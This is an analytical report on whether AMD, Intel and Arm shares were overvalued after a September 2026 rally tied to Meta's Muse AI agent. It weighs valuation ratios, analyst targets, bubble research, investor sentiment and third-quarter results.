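The forward ratio had not risen much since the summer. *One Warning Signal AMD Investors Can't Miss*, which appeared when AMD was up 143% for the year, put the shares at more than 42 times 2027 earnings. In October they were at just under 42 times, although the price had risen by about a quarter. Analysts had raised their profit forecasts almost as fast as the price rose. In the 90 days before Sirois wrote, the forecast for 2027 rose 18%. These revisions are the best answer to the claim that enthusiasm alone drove the shares up, although analysts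 can also be too optimistic.

The next table shows the yearly profit AMD would need to be worth $1 trillion at three price-earnings ratios. AMD has about 1.63 billion shares, so Sirois' figures imply a profit of about $6.6 billion in the past year and $25.4 billion in 2027.

| Price-earnings ratio | Profit needed for $1 trillion | Multiple of the past year's profit | Multiple of the 2027 forecast |
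|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (AMD's forward ratio) | $25 billion | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 25 | $40 billion | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 16.3 (Nvidia's forward ratio on September 21) | $61 billion | 9.3 | 2.4 |

Part of the jump from $6.6 billion to $25.4 billion is due to accounting. AMD's reported profit includes large charges for past acquisitions, which analysts usually leave out of their forecasts. The ratio of 161 therefore makes AMD look more expensive than it is.

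AMD pays no dividend, so a buyer at $1 trillion who wanted a return of 10% a year for five years would need the company to be worth about $1.61 trillion in 2031. If investors were then paying 25 times earnings, AMD would have to earn $64 billion that year, which means growing profit by 26% a year after 2027. At Nvidia's ratio of 16.3, it would have to earn $99 billion and grow by 40% a year. At 40 times earnings, it would need only $40 billion and growth of 12% a year. The buyer's return therefore depended on how much investors would pay for earnings in 2031 as well as on AMD's sales.

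Optimists often cite the PEG ratio, which is the price-earnings ratio divided by the expected yearly percentage growth in profit. Sirois gave AMD's as 0.626, and investors commonly treat anything below 1 as cheap. With a forward price-earnings ratio of 40, a PEG of 0.626 implies profit growth of about 64% a year. AMD might manage this for a year or two, but ten years of such growth would turn a $25 billion profit into about $3.6 trillion. The PEG ratio is a poor guide when growth is this fast, because it doesn't show how long the growth will last.

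Pessimists prefer to look at free cash flow, the money left after a company pays for its operations and investments. AMD's was 0.63% of its market value, while a 10-year US Treasury bond yielded nearly 5%. Its free cash flow fell by about 10% in the latest quarter, while its capital spending nearly tripled. That spending might produce more cash later, but it had not done so yet.

To justify its September 21 value at 40 times earnings, Intel would also have to earn about $16 billion a year. It lost $18.8 billion in 2024. Arm, worth about $342 billion, would need to earn $8.6 billion a year, but its entire revenue in the year to March 2025 was about $4 billion. Arm looks the most expensive of the three by this measure, and its shares also rose the most on September 21.

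### The price targets

The summary of Sirois' article says AMD had passed every analyst's price target, the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually within a year. The article itself says only that AMD was above the average target, and several higher targets were easy to find. The table compares those higher targets with AMD's price of $649.42 and the profit forecast for 2027.

| Target | Set | Difference from $649.42 | Multiple of expected 2027 profit |
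|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Sandler, $600 | September | −8% | 39 |
| Average of analysts, $629.21 | As of October 7 | −3% | 40 |
| Bank of America, $720 | September 25 | +11% | 46 |
| Citi, $800 | October 6 | +23% | 51 |
| Baird, $1,250 | July | +92% | 80 |

Bank of America raised its AMD price target because it saw a lasting surge in CPU demand from AI agents, according to The Bull's *AMD Shares Hit All-Time High As Price Target Raised* (2026). AMD's shares reached a record $639 that day.

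Of the 55 analysts Sirois counted, 44 recommended buying AMD, 11 recommended holding it and none recommended selling. Yet their average target implied a small loss, most likely because many had not updated their targets since the rally. For example, Moadel (2026), in *Wall Street Just Put a Monster Target on AMD*, reported that Citi's analyst Atif Malik had upgraded the shares in June. Citi still recommended buying, but its target was $575 until October 6, well below AMD's closing price on September 21.

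The count also casts doubt on a June downgrade by Barclays to "underweight", which normally means "sell". Insider Monkey's *CPU Demand Rapidly Rising Amid Expanding Agentic AI, Says Barclays* reported an "overweight" rating and a target of $665. Either Barclays changed its rating again or one of these reports is wrong.

Citi gave the most detailed reply to the valuation warnings when it raised its price target for AMD. *花旗：2030年CPU市场规模料达3000亿美元 将AMD目标价升至800美元* (金融界, 2026) reported that Citi expected the CPU market to grow by 60% a year until 2030, with AMD benefiting most, followed by Intel. In its October 6 report, Citi favored AMD partly because Meta was one of the largest customers of AMD's server business. Citi also mentioned other new personal agents, including GrokBot and Gemini Spark, so its forecast did not depend on Muse alone.

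Even if Citi is right about the market, CPU sales alone would probably not justify the share prices of AMD, Intel and Arm. If CPU makers sell $300 billion of processors in 2030 and keep 30% as profit, they will earn $90 billion. At 25 times earnings, that would be worth $2.25 trillion in 2030, or about $1.5 trillion in 2026 after discounting at 10% a year. The three companies were already worth about $2 trillion together on September 21, and Amazon and Nvidia will take some of the CPU market. The rest of the value has to come from other businesses, such as AMD's GPUs.

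Analysts at banks have an incentive to be optimistic because their employers earn fees when companies issue shares or buy each other, and commissions when clients trade. This helps to explain why none of 55 analysts recommended selling a share that had tripled in nine months, though it doesn't make Citi's forecast wrong.

### Products AMD had not yet shipped at scale

Sirois' main worry was Helios, AMD's new rack of MI450 GPUs, CPUs and networking gear. Customers had made very large commitments, which the industry measures by the equipment's electricity use. OpenAI had committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, Meta to up to 6 and Anthropic to up to 2. But AMD had not yet shipped Helios at scale. It expected the first Helios revenue at the end of the third quarter and much more in the fourth. Anthropic's first gigawatt was due to start in the first half of 2027.

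New hardware often arrives late. AMD expected yields, the share of output that works, to improve only over the first few quarters of production. Customers could also cause delays if their data centers lacked power or land. AMD replied that demand for Helios was "tracking ahead of our initial forecasts" and that its data center revenue would more than double in 2027.

A delay could lower Helios' share price both by postponing profits and by reducing investors' confidence. If all the profits came a year late but were otherwise unchanged, their present value would fall by only 9% at a discount rate of 10%. But if analysts cut their profit forecasts by 20% and investors then paid 30 times earnings instead of 40, the shares would fall by 40%.

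On September 21, investors bought AMD shares because of news about CPUs, but much of the profit that analysts expected in 2027 depended on Helios, a GPU system. AMD's shares could fall because Helios was late even if Muse was a great success, and they could rise even if Muse failed.

Sirois presented both sides and did not predict a fall. The publisher, 24/7 Wall St., discloses that sponsors may pay it for links, and the article promotes a free report on finding the next Nvidia. A site that makes money this way benefits when exciting shares get attention, whether an article is bullish or bearish.

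### Narrow breadth and Cramer's reply

Market breadth describes how many shares take part in a rise. Large companies count for more in most indexes, so a few of them can lift an index while most shares fall. Suppose ten companies make up 40% of an index and gain 5%, while the other 490 lose 2%. The index rises by 0.8%, although 98% of its members fell.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cramer's concentrated bet* (2026) reported that by September 28 market breadth was at its narrowest since the collapse of the dot-com boom. The article doesn't specify which of several measures it used, such as the number of rising shares or the gap between an index and its average member. Narrow breadth is a warning because the index depends on a few companies staying popular. It doesn't show when they will lose that popularity, or whether the other shares will catch up first.

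Jim Cramer, the host of CNBC's *Mad Money*, responded by recommending some of those popular companies. He said on that evening's program that Muse was driving a cycle of CPU demand for Intel, AMD and Arm, and that higher interest rates would not stop it. Intel had just fallen by 7 points and Arm by 8.5%, and Cramer called Intel's drop after its "parabolic run" a chance to buy. He also recommended energy companies. 24/7 Wall St. doesn't report whether he owned any of these shares.

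High interest rates would hurt AMD's shares even if Cramer is right that Meta will buy the CPUs it needs whatever the rate, because so much of the shares' value lies in distant profits. The shares trade at 41 times earnings, so if profit didn't grow, ten years of expected profit would equal only about a quarter of the share price.

A real product cycle can also end in a bubble. GMO (2026), a fund manager known for preferring cheap shares, argued in January that great inventions tend to cause great bubbles because everyone can see how important they are. Railways changed the world, but many of their investors lost money. Cramer made a case for CPU demand, but the valuation warnings were about how much of that demand share prices already reflected.

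### Fund managers feared a bubble and bought more

Professional investors were divided. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers, 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. The managers also named chip shares as the most crowded trade, meaning the one that too many investors have already made. The bank questioned 161 people, who together managed $453 billion, between October 2 and 8.

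The same managers had been buying more technology shares. A net 37% (the share holding more than their benchmark suggested minus the share holding less) were above their benchmark, up from 30% in September and the highest figure since August 2020. García Villarejo (2026), in *Los gestores temen una burbuja de IA en 2027*, noted the contrast between the managers' fears and their purchases.

Someone who expects a bubble in 2027 may also expect prices to rise until then. Fund managers are usually judged against an index, so one who sells a year too early can lose clients before being proved right. But if many plan to sell just before the peak, they can't all succeed, because each needs a buyer.

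Managers had been more careful in June, when a record 80% called chips the most crowded trade. They had just cut their net overweight in technology from 33% to 26%. 56% thought AI shares were in a "boom", and 21% saw "euphoria". So managers, like retail investors, grew more enthusiastic between June and October.

Some warnings covered the whole US market. In August, Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profit over ten years, stood at 41. The ratio has a long-run average of about 17 and reached 44 in December 1999. US shares were worth 240% of the country's yearly economic output. The article added that bubbles often last longer than people expect.

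### How often steep run-ups end in crashes

Economists disagree about whether anyone can recognize a bubble in advance. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on asset prices, argues that the word is only useful if someone can predict the fall. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on US industries since 1928. They looked for industries of at least ten companies that met three conditions:

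- The industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years.
- They beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years.
- They returned at least 50% over five years, which rules out many industries that were only recovering from a slump.

The researchers weighted each industry's return by company size and found 40 run-ups. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from a later high within the next two years, and 21 of the 40 run-ups (53%) ended in one. The chance of a crash in a random two-year period was 14%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2017). The chance rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 80% for those that had beaten it by 150.

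But Fama was right about average returns. Industries did about as well as the market in the two years after a run-up, because the ones that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then gained over 65% a year for three more years.

Even a correct warning usually came early. In the 21 run-ups that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average over the six months between the industry first meeting the conditions and the peak. Someone who held $100 of shares at the start of that period would have had $130 at the peak and $78 after a 40% fall. Selling at the start would have been better than holding through the fall, though it would have looked like a mistake while prices were still rising.

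The forty cases are a small sample, and they overlap. Four came from the dot-com boom alone. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the data to 2024, added older records from 1871 to 1938 and got very similar results, but they interpreted them differently. They think a boom mainly shows that an industry has become volatile, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found that another large gain became less likely.

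### Whether the chip shares met the definition

Strategists at Ned Davis Research found that chip shares as a group had met all three conditions by December 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). The two-year period in which a crash might follow had therefore begun more than nine months before the September rally and would end by December 2027. The historical rate of 53% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of a crash over that whole period, but not a forecast for any particular month. The strategists advised investors to avoid the shares "when the AI trade turns south", which is hard to do because nobody knows when that will happen.

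The definition is for industries, so it can't properly classify AMD, Intel and Arm individually, but their price gains still show how extreme the run-up was. By October 7 AMD had gained 219% in a year, against 16% for the S&P 500, and it easily met all three conditions. Intel's market value had roughly quadrupled in a year. Intel probably passed the five-year test too. Its shares cost about $53 in September 2021, and its value of $645 billion meant a price of at least $80 unless it had more than eight billion shares. Arm has no five-year record because it only listed its shares in September 2023.

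Firstlinks' *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* describes a 2025 study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood of individual US shares that boomed and then crashed. About 75% of them had halved within a year of their peak, according to the newsletter klementoninvesting, which ran the same article. The study's conditions for a boom include gains of more than 100% over both six and twelve months, and AMD met those in September. The study shows how quickly the shares fell, but it can't give the odds that a booming share like AMD will crash, because it included only shares that did.

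A crash would also affect owners differently depending on when they bought. A 40% fall from Monday's close would take AMD to about $369. People who bought on September 21 would lose two-fifths of their money, while those who bought in late March would still be up about 68%.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups ended in crashes more often when prices accelerated, volatility rose, companies issued more shares, newer companies rose faster than older ones and the whole market became more expensive. For the chip sector in 2026, the signs were mixed. Prices had accelerated by June, and the market's Shiller ratio was close to its 1999 high. But Nvidia had announced a $150 billion plan to buy back shares rather than issue them, although AMD had promised OpenAI up to 10% of its shares.

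In the US data, industries with rapidly growing sales had crashed about as often as the others. Fast sales growth was the bulls' favorite evidence, and AMD's data center revenue had grown by 107% in a year.

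## How the shares and the demand forecasts fared by December 2026

AMD's shares reached new highs in the two weeks after September 21, then lost all of that day's gain. On the morning of November 5 they were at their lowest price since July. Intel's shares had fallen more than 30% in one day the week before. Yet both companies reported rapid growth in server sales, and AMD raised its forecast for 2027.

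### Prices after the rally

The table shows the prices and daily moves that reporters published. A search found no December prices and no continuous series of closing levels for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, so the record ends on November 5. A dash marks a missing price.

| Date | AMD | Intel | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, September 18, close | $559.82 | about $104 | $275.61 |
| Monday, September 21, close | $615.52 | about $117 | $322.90 |
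| Wednesday, September 23, close | – | – | about $332.50 |
| Thursday, September 24, close | – | – | $304.35 |
| Wednesday, September 30, midday | $602.40 | $119.23 | – |
| Wednesday, October 7 | $649.42 | – | – |
| Thursday, October 15, just after the open | down 5% on the day | down 5.9% on the day | – |
| Friday, October 30 | – | down more than 30% on the day | – |
| Thursday, November 5, morning | down 12.2% on the day, to below about $504 | – | – |

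Intel's first two prices are estimates based on its market value of about $645 billion on September 21 and a count of about 5.5 billion shares, which is implied by the profit and earnings per share in Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

Arm was the first to fall, losing 8.5%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Arm leads Wednesday's losers with an 8.5% drop* (2026) dates the fall to "Wednesday, September 24", but September 24 was a Thursday. The site's separate list for Wednesday, September 23 names Expedia as the biggest loser and omits Arm, so the fall almost certainly came on Thursday. Arm still kept 61% of Monday's gain. The article gives no cause, and the search found none elsewhere. Meta rose 4.6% the same day, so investors do not seem to have turned against Muse.

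The search also found no explanation for Intel's drop of about $7 on September 28. The drop did not last, and by midday on September 30 Intel was up 3% on the day and slightly above its estimated September 21 close, based on prices reported in *Intel Rises 3% as Chip Contender Caps Off Surprisingly Strong September* (Moadel, 2026). AMD still had about three-quarters of its September 21 gain.

Chip shares then fell in October, and a VanEck fund that tracks them lost 7.22% over the six sessions to October 13. Jim Cramer blamed worries about memory prices in South Korea, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reddit's retail crowd turns bearish on SPY and Nvidia* (2026). A day later he pointed to high inflation, rising oil prices and the debts of smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. None of this concerned CPUs or Muse, but AMD and Intel fell more than Nvidia when trading opened on October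 15.

The November sell-off began with the US midterm elections. On November 4 Nvidia fell 6.5%, while Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each rose by more than 5%. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reddit's retail crowd goes all-in on AI stocks* (2026), Cramer said this was because investors expected the election results to slow data center construction. That would save Microsoft and Amazon money and make memory cheaper for Apple, but it would reduce chipmakers' sales. AMD rose only 1% that day, despite reporting strong results the evening before.

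AMD fell 12.2% the next morning. The selling was broad, with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, down 3.9% according to the site's market summary. The search found no report identifying the cause. Investors may have been acting on the same fear about data centers, although Cramer had warned that the November 4 move might last only a day.

AMD had traded at $503.60 on September 10, so its lowest price since July must have been below about $504, at least 18% below its September 21 close and 10% below its price before the rally. AMD hit that low during the session and may have recovered some of the loss by the close.

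Intel very probably lost its September 21 gain too. After a 30% fall on October 30, it would still have been above its September 18 price only if it had first risen to 27% above its September 21 close. Such a rise seems unlikely in a month when chip shares had twice sold off.

### Retail mood on Reddit

24/7 Wall St. publishes a ranking of the shares that Reddit users discuss most, with a mood label and counts of comments and upvotes. The site compiles the ranking at about 9:35 a.m. New York time, five minutes after trading opens.

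| Morning | AMD | Other labels in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Split; 273 comments, 1,800 upvotes | Meta bullish, S&P 500 fund split |
| October 7 | Bullish; 301 comments, 1,000 upvotes | Nvidia bullish, S&P 500 fund split |
| October 14 | Not in the top five | Nvidia and S&P 500 fund bearish |
| October 15 | Not in the top five | Nvidia and Micron bullish, chip fund and S&P 500 fund bearish |
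| November 5 | Bullish; 186 comments, 1,000 upvotes | Microsoft and Super Micro bullish |

Two days after AMD's record gain, Reddit users were talking about AMD a lot but disagreed on where its shares were going. On September 22, the site's headline called a fund that tracks the S&P 500 the only clear bullish bet. This is weak evidence against the claim that small investors were euphoric, since only some of them use Reddit, but the search found no reading closer to the rally.

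AMD got its "bullish" label on October 7, after its price had risen further. By November 5 the shares had lost at least 22%. A "split" reading had come before a gain, but two readings are too few to show that the labels work as a contrarian signal.

The labels can also change quickly. Nvidia's went from "bearish" to "bullish" between October 14 and 15, while its shares were falling. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reddit's chip stock picks vs. broad market skepticism, explained* (2026) noted that users liked individual chip companies but were gloomy about a fund that holds the whole industry. They may have thought they could pick the winners, or different people may have written the posts about the fund and those about the companies.

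Comment counts are a fair guide to how much attention a share is getting. They are a poor guide to what people are doing with their money, for several reasons that the rankings themselves illustrate:

- One discussion can count for several shares. On October 6, 24/7 Wall St. gave McDonald's and two other companies exactly 204 comments and 720 upvotes each, which looks like a single thread counted three times.
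- The order follows neither count. AMD ranked above the S&P 500 fund on October 7 with 301 comments to the fund's 482. On November 5 it ranked below Trump Media, which had fewer comments and fewer upvotes.
- People also comment on sales. The October 16 post by the trader who had sold AMD and a leveraged chip fund for a $16 million gain drew 602 upvotes and 147 comments, according to 24/7 Wall St. Readers who admired the profit were not necessarily buying.

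On November 5, too, users had probably written most of the posts before trading opened, when AMD's strong results were the latest news. The "bullish" label therefore doesn't show that small investors stayed loyal during the 12% fall, or that they bought more because of it.

### What AMD and Intel reported

The third-quarter results are a better test of demand than the share prices. Intel reported on October 29 and AMD on November 3, both for quarters that ended on September 26.

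| | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $13.4 billion, up 45% | $16.5 billion, up 21% |
| Data center revenue | $8.5 billion, up 97% | $7.3 billion, up 78% |
| Company's forecast for fourth-quarter revenue | About $17 billion | $15 billion to $16 billion |
| Analysts' forecast for fourth-quarter revenue | $16.2 billion | $15.61 billion |
| Share price on the next trading day | Up 1% | Down more than 30% |

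Dina (2026) pointed out in *AMD earnings* that AMD will sell more than Intel in a quarter for the first time if it meets its forecast. AMD's third-quarter revenue was slightly above the range of $12.7 billion to $13.3 billion that AMD (2026) had given in August.

AMD's data center revenue includes GPUs. Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026) reported that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled. AMD had expected growth of more than 80%. The published accounts give no dollar figure for server CPUs, but 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reported that AMD expected its AI chips to overtake them in the fourth quarter. CPUs therefore probably brought in at least half of the $8.5 billion, or about $4.25 billion.

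Companies were spending much more on server processors than a year earlier. Intel's data center sales grew quickly along with AMD's, so AMD was not just taking customers from Intel. Some of the extra spending went to higher prices instead of more chips. Intel's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 38.2% to 43%, which is consistent with higher prices, although cheaper production could also have caused it.

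Su credited agents with a good part of the growth and said they were "quickly becoming the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud." But Muse came out only 18 days before the quarter ended, and companies usually order servers months ahead, so almost none of the third-quarter growth can have been a response to Muse's popularity. Some of it may have come from Meta preparing for the launch.

AMD's new forecast for 2027 is better evidence for the bulls, because it came after the launch. In August AMD expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027, and in November it expected that revenue to double. For a given 2026 total, the new forecast is up to 18% higher than the old one. By comparison, raising CPU forecasts by about a tenth could have justified the three companies' extra gain on September 21. AMD said it raised its forecast because customers had expanded their plans and it had found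 more supply. The extra supply would have raised the forecast even if demand had stayed the same.

AMD also helps finance some of its customers. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that AMD put $1 billion into Meta's latest share offering and committed $5 billion to Anthropic. The Meta investment is small next to Meta's $60 billion agreement to buy AMD's chips, but orders from companies that AMD funds are slightly weaker evidence of independent demand.

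### Why Intel fell despite record server growth

Intel's shares had their steepest fall in decades after the company reported its fastest data center revenue growth in 15 years. They dropped about 16% soon after the results came out (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*) and had lost more than 30% by the next day (Wheatley, 2026; ServerNews, 2026, *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %*).

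The revenue forecast alone can't explain this, because its midpoint of $15.5 billion was less than 1% below what analysts expected. The profit forecast missed by much more, at 25 cents a share against the 44 cents analysts expected.

The main cause was falling PC sales. Intel expected its PC revenue to drop by 20%, or about $1.6 billion, from the third quarter to the fourth. It expected total revenue to fall by about $1 billion, so it must have expected the rest of its business to grow by about $600 million. Data centers had bought so much memory that it became scarce and expensive, which raised PC prices and reduced sales. The AI boom that increased demand for Intel's server chips was therefore also reducing demand for its PC chips, but on September 21 investors had been thinking mostly about the server chips.

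Intel also could not make enough server CPUs. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave three reasons, which Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, reported:

- Too few working chips were coming off one of its newer production lines, and each batch took too long.
- The whole industry was short of the substrates, or base layers, that Intel uses to package its latest server chips.
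- An explosion in October had killed two workers at a factory in Israel and shut it down, which would reduce shipments of older server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

These limits support the claim that demand exceeded supply, but they also show why high demand was not enough for shareholders. Intel earns nothing from an order it can't fill, and a customer who gives up waiting may buy from AMD or Arm. The shortage was uneven. An executive at a company that builds systems with Intel's chips told Martin that he had not seen a shortage among his business customers, most of whom were not yet building data centers for agents. He described hyperscalers as buyers who say "I'll take everything you have".

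Wheatley wrote that AMD had no such supply problems, but 东方财富网 reported that AMD's managers acknowledged on the same call that demand exceeded supply and named wafers, substrates, memory and packaging as limits on growth. Both reported that AMD had secured more supply for 2027.

### Muse's growth and its computing needs

On October 21 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported the figure but dated Muse's launch to August instead of September 8. Ten million accounts in six weeks is fast growth for an app that had fewer than a million daily users in late September, although accounts, like downloads, overstate daily use.

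Su repeated on AMD's call two weeks later that more than 10 million people had activated Muse in its first six weeks. She almost certainly got the figure from Meta, so her statement doesn't independently confirm it.

Meta, AMD and Intel are not reported to have said how many CPUs Muse uses, but a figure from AMD allows a new estimate. AMD's Helion design, sold for running agents, fits up to 144 of its newest processors into one rack, with nearly 74,000 threads in total. At two threads per Muse machine, a full rack could run about 37,000 machines at once without sharing threads.

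| Muse accounts | Racks if every machine is running | Racks if a tenth are running |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 270 | 27 |
| 100 million | 2,700 | 270 |
| 1 billion | 27,000 | 2,700 |

Each processor would need almost 2 TiB of memory to give each of 256 machines the 7.7 GiB that users saw, and Meta would need more racks for browsers and spare capacity. Even so, a few hundred racks could have held the machines for Muse's users in October. The new processors have twice as many threads as the ones users had found Muse running on, so Meta would need half as many chips for the same number of machines. AMD would have to charge much more for each chip to earn the same revenue.

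Zuckerberg also said Meta aimed to make Muse ten times as efficient in its use of computing power within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). If Meta succeeds, and people use Muse for the same tasks, 100 million users would need as much computing power as 10 million did in October. Much of the saving might come from the AI model, and that would reduce the need for GPUs more than for CPUs. Meta could also let people use Muse more if it cost less to run. Still, investors who multiplied September's computing needs per user by a billion users left out an efficiency gain that Meta had good reason to pursue.

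The search did not find Arm's results for the quarter. Arm did publish a test of CPUs on seven kinds of agent work, using a method it developed with Meta, OpenAI and Fujitsu. *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) reports Arm's claim that its chip was 20% faster on average than AMD's EPYC 9755 and that a rack of them would do nearly twice as much work. The rack figure comes from a model, and Arm has an interest in the result because it is selling the chip. The test does not measure how much work Muse gives the processors, but Meta's part in developing the method suggests that Meta was comparing suppliers carefully.

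### Which predictions held up

Critics of AMD's valuation had warned that investors might start paying less for each dollar of expected profit, and that happened. At $504, AMD's shares cost about 32 times the 2027 profit per share that analysts had forecast in early October, down from about 41 times on September 21. AMD had just raised its own outlook, so the shares did not fall because the company expected to earn less. Someone who sold at the close on September 21 missed a further rise of about 5.5% by October 7 but avoided a later fall to at least 18% below the selling price.

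AMD began shipping its Helios racks on schedule, and by early November Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were all running work on them, so critics' worries about AMD's products had so far proved wrong. Worries about its cash were better founded. Dina reported that AMD's free cash flow had fallen by almost two-thirds, partly because the company was stocking up on parts for products it expected to sell.

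AMD was down about 22% from its October 7 price, well short of the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash. Intel may have come closer to 40%, but their test applies to whole industries, and the test period for chip shares runs until December 2027.

Cramer correctly predicted that demand for CPUs would stay strong, but he misjudged how that would affect Intel's shares. He had called their drop on September 28 a chance to buy, but they then fell 30%. Anyone who took his advice would have needed them to rise by 43% in the next month to break even.

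The narrower claim that Muse itself would transform the CPU market remains untested. In a July presentation, two months before the launch, AMD (2026) put the market for data center CPUs at about $26 billion in 2025 and $220 billion in 2030. Su repeated the 2030 figure of about $220 billion on the November call. AMD had become more optimistic about 2027, but even with 10 million Muse accounts, its published forecast for 2030 was unchanged and still well below Citi's $300 billion.

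That forecast implies growth of about 53% a year and a market of roughly $40 billion in 2026. Intel's data center revenue and half of AMD's add up to about $11.6 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $46 billion. Intel's figure includes some products that aren't CPUs, and the total leaves out Arm-based chips such as Amazon's, but the market seems to be at least keeping pace with the forecast.

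Ten weeks is about a twentieth of the time between the rally and the end of 2030. The market would have to keep growing by 53% in each of the next four years, and one slow year would be hard to make up. If growth dropped to 20% in 2028, for example, it would have to reach 73% in both 2029 and 2030.
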